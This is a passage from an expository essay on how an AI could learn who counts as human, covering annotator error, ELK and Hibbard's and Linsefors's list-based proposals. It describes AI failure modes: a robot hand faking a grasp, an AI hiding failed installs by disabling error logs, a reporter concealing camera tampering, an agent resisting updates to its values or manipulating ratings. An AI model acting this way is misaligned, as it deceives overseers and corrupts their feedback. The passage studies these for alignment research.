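where *vᵢ* stands for frame *i*, *uᵢ* for the utterance that went with it, and τ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when a frame matches its own utterance much better than it matches the others. The other half does the same with frames and utterances exchanged. Nobody told the network which object a sentence was about, or whether it was about anything in view.

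The test gave the network a word and four frames of the child's surroundings, and the network had to choose the frame that showed the thing named. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 words, against 25% for guessing. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched their frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, which shows that the network had learned from how they were paired. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test.

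Direct labels worked better. A simple classifier on top of the same kind of image encoder scored 81.6% with thousands of labelled frames, and 65.9% with 1% of them. Based on the number of examples each method used, Vong and colleagues conservatively estimated that it takes at least seven natural utterances to replace one labelled example. The network also had trouble outside the child's surroundings. On photographs of single objects against a white background, covering 64 words, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

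None of the 22 words was "person". The closest were "hand" and "foot", and the network failed on "hand" because the family mostly said it while the child was playing with sand, so the network associated the word with sand. The network also did badly on "toy", apparently because toys look so different from one another, and it generally did worse on words whose examples varied more. Both problems could easily affect "human", since people come in many sizes and postures, and a family that often says "Mummy" and "Grandpa" probably rarely says "human".

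Vong and Lake (2026) extended the work to three children and about 500 hours in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, using automatic transcripts. Separate networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 kinds of thing, so the first result wasn't specific to one family. With about 3.5 times as much data from the original child, accuracy on the 22 words rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%, although the transcripts were also somewhat worse. The child with the lowest of the three scores had parents who often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. By Vong and Lake's measure, only 4.4% of the utterances in her data closely matched the picture, compared with 7.6% for the child with the highest score. They conclude that the number of well-matched examples matters most.

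Who directs the camera also matters. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, researchers cropped head-camera video to the spot where a toddler was looking. Twelve minutes of play were enough for a self-supervised model to learn to recognise individual objects from different angles, and models trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse. Toddlers look at an object for a long time while they turn it over in their hands. A robot filming from a shelf would not get this help, even if it filmed for much longer.

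### A built-in cue for hands

A learner with little data could also start with a hint about what to look for. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) tried this for hands in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*. Hands are hard to learn because they are small and change shape constantly. But they make objects move, which few other things in a room do, so their program looked for "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and changes it.

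To detect mover events, the program divided the picture into small cells. It registered an event when a cell had been still for two seconds, motion flowed in and out within a second, the cell stayed still for another two seconds, and its contents looked different from before. The program could therefore detect a hand taking a cup from a table without knowing what a hand or a cup was.

About 65% of the mover regions that the program selected contained hands. When Ullman and colleagues instead selected regions that were visually striking, looked like objects, or were typical of pictures of people, fewer than 2% contained hands. Selecting regions with any kind of motion gave about 17%. They trained a first hand detector on the mover regions. About 97% of what it marked as hands were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly those gripping something. The program then followed each detected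 hand for a couple of seconds to collect new shapes, and learned where hands sit in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on video labelled by people. The whole project used about 65 minutes of footage.

The program used the same cue to learn where people look. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so each mover event gave the program a face and a probable direction of gaze. From these pairs, it learned to estimate the gaze of people it had never seen almost as accurately as human observers. However, it relied on a ready-made face detector, so it started with much of what it needed to locate people.

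*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* concludes from this work that a learner that merely matches the statistics of its input will miss things that matter greatly to an animal but have only a faint statistical presence in what it sees. Young indigo buntings, for example, memorise the constellations long before they leave the nest and need to navigate by them. The article suggests that humans have similar built-in signals for faces, hands and intentions.

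V-JEPA 2 weakens the strong form of this argument. Its features support good recognition of human movements even though it has no built-in cue for movers. But it used nearly a million times as much video as Ullman and colleagues did, and its probe needed labels. A built-in cue and a very large amount of video may partly substitute for each other.

The cue picks out things that act on other things. In most homes people do most of this, but the cue also tends to misclassify machines that do it. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who see an artificial device move objects often enough would come to expect of it what they expect of hands. A household robot with the same bias would probably put its own gripper in the category, along with any other machine that moves objects.

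*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) examined what a learner gains from having the concept "animate" before it learns something harder. Each scene contained two objects and an actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, that moved to one of them. The two objects then changed places, and the actor moved again. A girl would go to the same object in its new place, while a suitcase would return to the same spot. One network was given an unexplained tag, "animate" or "inanimate", with each actor, and an otherwise identical network was not. With 320 training examples, the first network predicted every test move correctly. The second predicted about 80% correctly, and only 87% with four times as many examples.

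The tag was a generous hint, because it completely determined how the actor behaved in this artificial world. A further experiment was fairer, because both networks saw whether the actor moved by itself. One network first learned to sort actors into the two classes from 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from 640, and was nearly perfect. The other had to learn everything at once, and reached about 60% accuracy with 640 examples and 85% with the largest set. The order in which a system learns concepts can therefore reduce the data it needs, at least in scenes made of icons. But "animate" includes the dog, so the robot would still need labels to separate dogs from people.

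### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Unlabelled learning helps here only if one of the resulting features corresponds to what we mean by "human". There is a theoretical argument that one should. In *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala considers the hypothesis that for a given task and kind of data, there is one best way to organise the data. If so, an AI and a human brain might arrive at the same concepts by very different mechanisms.

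In a comment on the post, jacob_cannell argued that this is more than a hypothesis. He reasoned that a well-defined optimisation problem has only one optimal solution, apart from different encodings of it, so learners that come close to the optimum should resemble one another. As evidence, he noted that the first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first layer of most machine vision systems develop the same kind of filters when they learn from natural images.

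Sotala replied that the conclusion needs two more assumptions: that the best organisation is the same for living cells as for a digital computer, and that the brain has come close to it. He doubted that the first was literally true, and thought the second depended on the subject. Brains combine sight and touch almost optimally, but evolution has had little time to prepare them for abstract mathematics. Another commenter, torekp, asked whether anyone knows what the brain was optimised for. This seems the more serious difficulty if the shared optimum is meant to include social concepts, because filling in missing patches of video is a different task from living among relatives and rivals.

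John Wentworth's post *Alignment by Default* (2020) extends the hope from concepts to values. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if many different learners would find it useful for describing the world. If human values were a natural abstraction, a system could learn them from unlabelled data, and a modest number of imperfect labels might then be enough to identify them. He thought this plausible but not likely. The prospects look better for "human" in the ordinary sense, since people are distinct physical objects whose behaviour is much easier to predict once a system groups them as one kind of thing.

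*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that tests the convergence claim fairly directly. The researchers showed people and vision models sets of three images and asked them to choose the odd one out. Given a birthday cake, a tapir and a sheep, people and models all chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most models chose the cat because of superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background. The researchers found similar systematic differences in many kinds of model, including ones trained without labels. Since most models made the same mistake, they may have converged more with one another than with people.

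A public collection contains millions of human judgments about images, but they cover only a few thousand images, and powerful models trained on it directly soon overfitted those images and forgot earlier skills. So the researchers froze one strong model and trained a small adapter on top of it. They used this "teacher" to generate millions of human-like judgments about a million new images, and then trained other models fully on those judgments. Afterwards, the models' internal representations of two dogs were closer together, and those of an owl and a truck were further apart. The retrained models agreed with people much more often, learned new categories better from a single image, and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image.

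This is evidence against the idea that prediction or classification alone will reproduce the way we organise the world. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a model will have some usable feature for ordinary people, because the models handled the easy comparisons well. A small adapter on a frozen model could also imitate human choices, which suggests that much of the needed information was already in the model but had too little weight. The differences between models and people should matter more for boundary cases. Most people put the fox with the cat, which requires disregarding the background and going by the kind of animal in each picture. Counting an embryo or an emulated brain among people requires looking even further past appearances.

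### What video leaves open

In the robot's recordings, the man on the family's television looks like a man and is made of the same sort of pixels as the mother. Treating the two differently would help a system predict video, because a plate that breaks on the screen leaves no pieces on the carpet. The robot could learn this difference from enough footage of rooms with televisions in them, but none of the benchmarks for V-JEPA 2 measures whether that model has learned it. The filter on the model's YouTube training data was partly meant to reduce cartoon-like footage, so it may have removed useful examples of drawn people.

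Video gives the robot even less information about what a person thinks. A system can predict what a cook will do one second from now using little more than the position of her hands and the things within reach. Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the system predicts further ahead, where her plans would begin to matter. Even a perfect forecast might leave several states of mind possible, since the same behaviour can come from different wants.

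Predicting video doesn't in itself require the robot to decide whether an unusual being counts as a person. The robot may learn exactly how the computer running the grandfather's emulation will behave, and it will predict the same lights and fans whether or not it counts the emulation as a person. Considering the question would help only when the robot had to predict how people treat the machine, for example whether they turn it off without hesitation.

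Text helps here because people frequently write about actors, dolls, funerals and the moral status of embryos, and they often state facts that no camera could record. For example, if a robot reads that the man on television died in 1987, it knows that nobody needs to ask him what he wants. On boundary cases, however, text contains both the disagreement and the arguments. A system that predicts text well will learn which people call an embryo a person and which do not, but predicting text doesn't require it to choose between them.

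Captions and text also don't guarantee that a system will apply what it has learned about people to a scene. Treger and Ullman gave their prediction task to models that handle both images and text, and to 200 adults, who each watched one short video. Newer models have since overtaken some of those tested. Each video showed either a living actor or an object pushed by a pendulum. After the two target objects had changed places, the viewer chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

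| | Living actor | Pushed object |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |

A model that ignored the difference between a girl and a ball, and always predicted a return to the same place, would score 0 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to that pattern, although it can presumably identify a girl when shown one. GPT-5.2 tended toward the opposite pattern. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults in both conditions, so training on huge amounts of images and text can produce the right behaviour, though not reliably. Older models from the same four families mostly did worse.

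The "correct" answer for a living actor is partly a convention, since a girl who walked to the cake may want the bag next time, and a quarter of the adults predicted something else. The figures were also icons, not filmed people. The results are still a warning for a robot that has to act on its category, because a system can name what is in front of it correctly and still predict that it will behave like a ball.

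### The frozen world-model

Steiner argues that a value learner fails if its world-model is frozen before anyone teaches it values. That would rule out the easiest way to combine the two stages, which is to train a world-model on video and text, freeze it, and then teach it values with a few labels. One reason for the failure is that labels can only select or combine features that the frozen model already has. If the model never learned a feature from prediction that separates a sleeping grandfather from a lifelike wax figure, more labels will not create one.

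Two experiments with frozen encoders illustrate the limit. Assran and colleagues point out that the information in the encoder limits what their robot planner can do. In the study of the child's recordings, giving the labelled classifier ten times as many labels improved it from 77.2% to only 81.6%. Ambiguous frames may partly explain the small gain, but one would also expect it if the frozen features contained little more useful information.

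Retraining the whole model, rather than keeping it frozen, takes far more data. The Google DeepMind researchers needed millions of judgments to do this safely, and had to generate them with a teacher model. That works for foxes and starfish, because people largely agree about them and the teacher can extend the pattern. For embryos and emulations, the teacher would be guessing, and its millions of judgments would look like human opinions.

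An AI whose world-model keeps changing can lose track of what a concept refers to, as in Soares's example of the AI that replaced its atomic physics and lost track of diamond. Sotala raised a similar difficulty about a network that translates an AI's internal concepts into language. As the concepts change, designers have to retrain the translator, but they can't be sure what the new concepts correspond to, so they have no reliable examples to retrain it with. Jacob_cannell suggested training everything together, so that the language and the concepts adjust to each other from the start. If that is right, people would have to keep supplying labels for as long as the robot's world-model is changing, and a single early batch would not be enough, however well they chose it.

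## What labels reveal about annotators' beliefs

However good its world-model, a robot that learns from labels is learning from somebody's opinions. Suppose the household robot sends the mother a batch of still pictures every evening, and she taps "human" or "not human" on her phone. One picture shows the hall at dusk, where a coat stand with a hat on top looks like a man, and she taps "human". The coat stand produced the image, the image gave her the belief that a man was standing there, and the belief led to the label:

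$$\text{object}\;\to\;\text{image}\;\to\;\text{belief}\;\to\;\text{label}$$

The robot has to learn about the object from the mother's label, and errors can arise at every step between the two. The picture may cut off the foot of the coat stand, the mother may look too briefly, or her thumb may slip. A slip of the thumb is a random error, because nothing in the picture predicts it. Mistaking the coat stand for a person is a systematic error, which she will probably repeat whenever the light is poor.

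According to the annotator-belief hypothesis, a label records what the annotator believed the object was. When the mother correctly labels a picture of the toddler at lunch, "is human" and "the mother believed it was human" give the same answer. If she mislabeled a picture because she was mistaken about the object, the label would match her belief and not the object.

### What the errors add up to

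Suppose that 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, all of them systematically. A robot that treats the errors as random noise at a rate of 1% gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and each wrong label a probability of 0.01. One way to measure how badly a hypothesis fits is to count the bits needed to encode the data under it, which is log₂(1/*p*) for an event of probability *p*. Each correct label takes 0.0145 bits, which makes 144 bits for all 9,900. Each wrong label takes 6.64 bits, which makes 664 for all 100. Together that is

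$$10{,}000\times\left[0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}+0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\right]\approx 10{,}000\times 0.0808 = 808\ \text{bits.}$$

Now consider a hypothesis that includes a model of the mother's eyesight and habits and predicts all 100 errors. Under it the labels take no bits at all, but the hypothesis itself is longer. If it takes *k* more bits to describe than "is human, with random errors", and the robot's prior halves with every extra bit, the odds in favour of the annotator model are

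$$2^{\,808-k}.$$

The robot will therefore prefer the annotator model if *k* is below 808. That is about 100 characters of plain text, which is very little room to describe a person's eyesight from scratch. But a robot that has already learned from video and text how things look to people in dim light may need only a short addition. So the unlabelled data that reduces the number of labels a robot needs also shortens the description of the annotator model.

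| Labels | Bits saved by predicting every error, if 1% are wrong | Bits saved, if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 808 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 8,079 | 1,141 |

The annotator model saves more bits as the number of labels grows, while the length of its own description stays the same. Suppose that description takes 5,000 extra bits. With 10,000 labels, "is human" is still well ahead. The two hypotheses are tied at about 62,000 labels, and with 100,000 the annotator model is ahead by 3,079 bits. More labels of the same kind can therefore strengthen the case for the wrong hypothesis.

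Assuming that the model predicts every error is generous, but a less accurate model would also save bits. Suppose all the mistakes occur in 200 pictures of coat stands and similar objects at dusk, and the mother mislabels half of them. A model that only identifies these difficult pictures needs one bit for each to record whether she got it wrong. That takes 200 bits and still saves 608. If the errors were random, no model of the mother could predict them or save any bits.

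The calculation gives the robot a reason to model its annotators' mistakes, but the robot can do so in two ways. It could conclude that "human" means "believed to be human", or that the mother is trying to label humans and misjudges coat stands at dusk. Both hypotheses contain the same model of the mother, fit the labels equally well and are about equally complex. They differ only in whether the word refers to the object or to her belief about it, and her labels can't show which is correct.

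The difference between the two readings matters little for recognising ordinary people, because both give the same label to 99% of the pictures. It matters far more once the robot acts on the category. If the robot's goal is to have as many contented "humans" as possible, and "human" means what the annotators believe is human, it could succeed by arranging what the annotators see.

### Why negative examples do not help

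Steiner states the problem more broadly in *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* He argues that the true explanation for the training examples is that humans picked them, so designers are in a sense hoping that the AI is not smart enough to discover this. He imagines examples optimised to persuade people rather than to be good, and a series of flashing lights that would make someone press the button to include it in the training set. The lights could do this without giving the person any belief about what they show, so Steiner's hypothesis covers anything that makes a person supply a label, including mistaken belief.

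In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski describes designers who show an AI many examples of bridge-building and of other scenes, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier judges camera pictures, the AI can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can add this trick to the training set as a negative example, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the AI keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

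Demski then considers a better design, in which the AI first learns a world-model from unlabelled data and the classifier judges the state of that model instead of the picture. Such an AI might reject even a new trick for the right reason, that nobody has built a bridge. If the world-model changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, much as Soares suggested for the diamond-making AI.

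However, the world-model also contains the people who label the data, so "building a bridge" could mean "being one of the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". Demski notes that this hypothesis will always be at least as accurate as the intended one. Negative examples can't refute it, because a situation that people labelled negative is not one they labelled positive.

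His remedy is to let people give feedback on the AI's hypotheses as well as on examples. They could classify made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is evaluating anything. For "human", the designers might describe a planet without cameras and ask annotators whether a shepherd there is human. If they say yes, the word can't mean "thing in a picture that someone labelled".

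The same method could help with the coat stand. If the made-up case describes the figure in the hall as a coat stand that looks like a man, "would look human in a photograph" predicts the wrong answer. But "what annotators would think after reading the description" still predicts the right one, because answers about imaginary worlds also depend on people's beliefs. The method then depends on whether the description is accurate and complete. Demski acknowledges that the AI would have to explain its learned models in terms people understand, which he considers a large problem of its own. A reply in the comments accepts the intuition that designers should be able to tell the system what mistake it is making, but concludes that they have to change how it gets feedback.

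### Reporting the facts or the annotator's opinion

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the same ambiguity in an AI that answers questions. Its imaginary AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it must work out what will happen in the vault, including whether a robber will tamper with the camera. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The designers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

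Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* expresses in human terms what the predicting part has worked out. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers agree on the simple scenes. But if a robber takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. In the household, the robot's heat sensor may show that the figure in the hall is at room temperature. A direct translator would use that reading, while a human simulator would report what the mother sees in the picture.

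Any mistake by the annotators favours the human simulator, since it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, the designers can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The mother's error rate of 1% is more than a hundred times too high.

They suggest several ways to cope with annotators' errors. Training could penalise an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, which would reduce the effect of arbitrary choices. A separate AI could point out how an annotator might be wrong, and the designers could leave out any case where she then becomes unsure. The designers could also look for the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations, and check or discard those. In practice, they would train many reporters and treat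 a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering.

ARC expects remedies like these to deal with bad data and considers another problem more fundamental. If the annotators never err, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, and nobody knows which one training will produce. Yudkowsky, whom ARC cites, puts more weight on the errors. He expects that, for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best model of how the labels relate to the examples will always include the person who presses the button. The 808-bit calculation supports him while systematic errors remain, but removing them all would not determine which reporter training produces.

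Breaking the tie by penalising the human simulator is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the scenes that a person would think possible, which makes its answers vary more but no more truthful. These are thought experiments. ARC rejects a training strategy if someone can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so the report shows how a reporter could go wrong but not how often.

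### Crediting feedback to what people believed

If the robot learns a model of its annotators anyway, it could use that model to interpret their labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge an AI's behaviour and training reinforces what they approve of. Its motivating example is an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand moved in front of the ball so that it only seemed to grasp it, and the human evaluator gave positive feedback. Ordinary training treats that feedback as approval of what the hand did, whereas Lang and Forré would treat it as approval of what the evaluator believed the hand had done, which was to grasp the ball.

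They represent a belief as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature that the evaluator thinks is present. In simplified notation, let β(*x*) be the believed strengths when the evaluator sees clip *x*, φ(*s*) the real strengths in situation *s*, and *w* the value that the evaluator places on each feature. Then

$$\text{approval of } x = w\cdot\beta(x),\qquad \text{real value of } s = w\cdot\varphi(s).$$

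The learner observes the approval. If it knows β, it can solve for *w* and then apply *w* to the real features instead of the believed ones.

A small example with invented scores shows what the learner can and can't recover. It has two features, "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball".

| Clip | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper grasp | Grasped | Grasped | 1 |
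| Hand in front of ball, seen from the front | In front, not grasped | Grasped | 1 |
| Hand lying idle | Neither | Neither | 0 |
| Hand in front of ball, seen from the side | In front, not grasped | In front, not grasped | 0 |

The clip of the proper grasp gives "ball grasped" a value of 1. The misleading clip adds nothing, because the evaluator has the same belief about it. The first three clips leave the value of "hand in front of ball" undetermined, since the evaluator never believes this happened. The learner doesn't credit the approval to the trick, but it has no evidence about whether the evaluator would mind the trick. The side view provides that evidence and gives the feature a value of 0.

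More generally, suppose two sets of values, *w* and *w*′, predict the same approval for every clip. Their difference *d* then satisfies *d*·β(*x*) = 0 for all clips. This ambiguity is harmless if *d*·φ(*s*) = 0 for every situation, because *w* and *w*′ then give the same value to everything that can really happen. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no harmful ambiguity remains. If the model is incomplete, even unlimited feedback on the same clips will not resolve the ambiguity. In one of their worked examples, an evaluator doesn't notice a security vulnerability in a program. Feedback on that program alone would not close this kind of gap.

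The same approach can apply to the category "human". If the robot knows that the mother believed the coat stand was a man in a hat, it learns from her label that men in hats are human and learns nothing about coat stands. A picture of the coat stand at noon would serve the same purpose as the side view. A useful picture is therefore one that corrects her belief, and a thousand more pictures taken at dusk may not include one.

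The hard part is knowing β. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a richer list of features in place of the evaluator's exact list, as long as it can reconstruct the evaluator's features as weighted sums of its own. The same sums must work for both the believed strengths and the real ones. They suggest that the internal representations of a large pretrained model, adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, could provide such a list. This is plausible for ordinary objects, because such models have learned a great deal about them from text. But it depends on the model representing both what a hurried person would see and what is really there. Lang and Forré left empirical tests to future work.

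*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, includes a small test. An AI has to install software, and the person judging it sees only a log file. The AI can switch off error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log that shows nothing, ordinary RLHF teaches the AI to hide its failures. In a slightly different task, if the person is too suspicious of such a log, the AI learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read.

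Lang and colleagues compared two learners on four versions of these tasks, using a simulated human. The ordinary learner, which assumed that the human saw everything, learned a suboptimal policy in all four. The other learner was given an exact model of the human's beliefs, which nobody has for a real annotator, and it found the best policy in three. It failed in the remaining version because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI switched off the error messages, so the learner could infer only an average value for the two outcomes from the human's choices, even with infinite data.

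Annotators' labels can depend on what they believe an AI is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator comparing two routes for a self-driving car, one straight along the edge of a cliff and the other longer but safe. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes should prefer the detour, even though both want the car to arrive safely. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an AI's abilities led to a statistically significant change in their preferences.

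Dandekar and colleagues studied beliefs about what an AI can do, so their results are only indirect evidence about mistaken identity. But they found that simple interventions shifted those beliefs, which suggests an easy remedy. Telling the mother that there is a coat stand in the hall might improve her labels more than any statistical correction afterwards.

### When annotators disagree

The family could also ask the father and an aunt to label the same pictures, and let the majority decide. If each of the three mislabels 1% of the pictures, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong on about 0.03%. But if all three mistake the same coat stands for men, the majority will still be wrong on 1%, the same as the mother alone.

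Statistical methods that recover the true labels from several annotators generally need some version of the independence assumption. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states one version, in which errors depend on neither the true label nor the content and so must come from inattention or pure mistakes. Clear rules for classifying each type of case make this assumption more realistic. But a rule such as "label only living people" doesn't help an annotator who sincerely sees a living man.

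Shared errors can also corrupt the test meant to reveal them. If the mother's labels serve as the answer key, a recogniser that copies her mistakes scores 100% and one that labels everything correctly scores 99%. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) warns that systematic and consistent mislabelling makes the results of language model tests misleading in the same way. Its remedy, for judging what someone thinks about a topic, is to find the person's other posts before annotators label again. This gives the annotators better evidence, whereas a vote would only combine more opinions based on the same poor evidence.

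Annotators can disagree without anyone making an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as measurement, as survey researchers treat questionnaire answers, and distinguishes several reasons why labels vary. The item may be ambiguous, an annotator may consistently favour certain labels, or the same person may answer differently on different days. The paper also offers a method for judging whether a task has one true answer for everybody or a different one for each person.

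A robot can become overconfident about boundary cases if it treats disagreement about a word's meaning as error. Suppose that 100 annotators see an accurate description of an embryo and differ only about what "person" covers, so that 40 label it a person and 60 do not. If the robot assumes a single true answer and independent errors at a rate of 10%, it will multiply the evidence from the 20 surplus votes and calculate odds of 9^20, or about 10^19 to 1, that the embryo is not a person. With 1,000 annotators divided in the same proportion, the odds would be even higher.

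The annotator-belief hypothesis helps here. If the robot treats each label as evidence of one annotator's concept, it will learn that people dispute the concept, roughly how widely, and perhaps which considerations move them to one side or the other. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the third edition of a shared task on learning from disagreement, belong to a field that models differences between annotators in language tasks instead of averaging them. Such a model can describe the dispute without settling it, as can a system that predicts text.

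### Errors that every annotator shares

A robot can sometimes correct a mistake that all its annotators make. Suppose the whole family takes the coat stand for a man. If the robot has learned from thousands of correct labels that living people are warm, a cold reading from its heat sensor gives it a reason to doubt the label. It can then turn on the light and ask again. This works because the family's beliefs are right in most conditions and the family would change its mind once it saw the object clearly.

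The robot has nothing comparable to work with when annotators agree on a mistake under all conditions, after every explanation and with every instrument. For example, annotators in a slave-owning society might all sincerely believe that slaves are not persons. They see the people in front of them accurately, so the robot would find no difference to correct between what an image shows and what they believe it shows. A perfect model of their beliefs would reproduce the exclusion, and another million labels would confirm it. Lang and Forré's method can't help either, because it corrects evaluators' beliefs about what has happened and takes their values as given. To treat the exclusion as an error, the robot would need a standard that does not come from these annotators' labels.

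## Starting from known people and letting them extend the list

The slaves in that society knew they were persons and could have corrected the labels, but nobody had asked them to label anything. If designers choose the annotators permanently, anyone they leave out stays out. The AI could instead begin with a starter list of people and let them decide who else belongs on it. Everyone who joins then helps to judge the next candidate.

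### Hibbard's two agents

Hibbard's 2001 proposal relied on a recogniser of happy faces. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) used a list of people instead. He starts from the problem that only a powerful AI can learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. His solution divides the work between two agents.

The first agent only observes. It records a history *h*₀ of people, objects and conversations, and then reports the program that best explains the record:

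$$\lambda(h_0)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h_0\mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$$

Here *q* is a candidate program and |*q*| is its length in bits, so the last factor gives short programs more weight. To learn how people respond to an AI, the first agent needs to observe an AI talking to them. Many simpler "surrogate" agents talk to people in its place, and Hibbard assumes they are safe. He proves that the first agent gains nothing from a false report, because the history is complete before it computes its model.

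The second agent acts. Its designers compile an explicit list *D*₀ of the humans who exist when they switch it on. To evaluate a possible future *z*, the agent lets a simulated version of each listed person explore that future and rate it from 0 to 1. If *r_d*(*z*) is the rating from person *d*, the future's value is

$$u(z)=\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d\in D_0} f\big(r_d(z)\big).$$

The function *f* rises more steeply at low ratings, so the agent gains more by helping someone who is badly off than by helping someone who is content. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard lets simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

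The agent also has to find each listed person in its model. In the book, each person on the list has their own surrogate, which talks only to them. The agent can therefore identify the mother as whoever her surrogate is talking to. This method is simple, but it would fail if she lent her phone to the toddler or let a chatbot answer for her.

The list of people and their ratings are both fixed at the moment the second agent starts. A household robot that used people's future ratings could drug the family into rating everything 1. If it used a future list, it could leave the family alone and create new people who give high ratings. For example, if three people rate their lives at 0.5 and the robot creates 97 others who rate everything 1, the average rises to 0.985, leaving *f* aside. With the list and the ratings fixed, the robot gains nothing from either trick, because ratings given later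 and people created later don't count.

Death requires a similar precaution. If three people rate a future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. Removing the third person from the list when he dies would raise the average to 0.9. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, so the third person's death would lower the average to 0.6.

### Who joins later

A permanently fixed list would leave out everyone born after the start. Near the end of the 2012 paper, Hibbard asks whether the agent should update the list to "those judged to be human by consensus of members" at the previous step. He answers that the agent should redefine its values periodically to keep up with births and changes in what people want, but that this carries risks. Proofs that certain agents will not alter their own goals don't apply here, because the update is part of how the agent works and not an action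 it chooses.

In the book, Hibbard is firmer that the agent must update. He sees a bigger risk in an AI continuing to serve outdated values, and asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He calls consensus "one approach" to updating the list to admit beings "created by novel means" who deserve to have their values represented, which would include boundary cases such as an emulated brain. Looking back in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he treats the periodic relearning of people's values as part of the original design.

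He doesn't specify how much agreement counts as a consensus. If it means unanimity among eight billion people, a single objector could keep every newborn off the list.

An AI that judges its plans by today's list could also have a reason to prevent the update, because tomorrow's list may include people who want something else. Hibbard warns of a similar inconsistency, in which an agent models its values as constant although its own design keeps changing them, and says this might lead the agent to modify that design.

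### Linsefors's growing list

Linda Linsefors's post *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition* starts with a list of people that covers far less than all of humanity. She calls the idea speculative and intends it for use in case nobody manages to define consciousness well enough to point an AI at it. Her method teaches the AI by example. Because no set of examples is ever complete, she concludes that the AI must keep learning forever and needs an endless supply of training data, which comes from the people it has already recognised.

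The designers build in a minimal notion of a person as a process that the AI can and should model as having beliefs and preferences. Every person is supposed to meet this condition, but some things that are not persons meet it too. It rules out the family's sofa, but not the dog, and perhaps not a chess program.

The AI then needs a first detector, which could be a program that recognises human faces or one particular person whom the AI can question. The designers also build in the belief that people are better than chance at detecting other people, so the AI can treat the answers of people it has recognised as evidence about who else is a person.

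Finally, they give the AI the goal of satisfying the combined preferences of all persons. This gives the AI a reason to look for anyone it has missed, so it keeps asking. Linsefors expects it to learn first that humans are persons and perhaps later to include aliens, emulations or animals. She also points out that what the AI learns from examples does not depend on a particular way of describing the world. This is an advantage over the diamond-making AI that Soares imagined, because an AI that has changed its world-model could show people the same candidates and ask again.

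Her criterion is that the AI considers you a person if most previous persons consider you one. Written as an update rule, with *L_t* for the list at step *t*, this becomes

$$L_{t+1}=\Big\{x:\ \text{more than } \tfrac12|L_t| \text{ members of } L_t \text{ judge } x \text{ to be a person}\Big\}.$$

The rule applies to current members as well as to newcomers, so people can also lose their place.

### When the majority can be trusted

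Suppose the list has 101 members, each of whom judges a candidate correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

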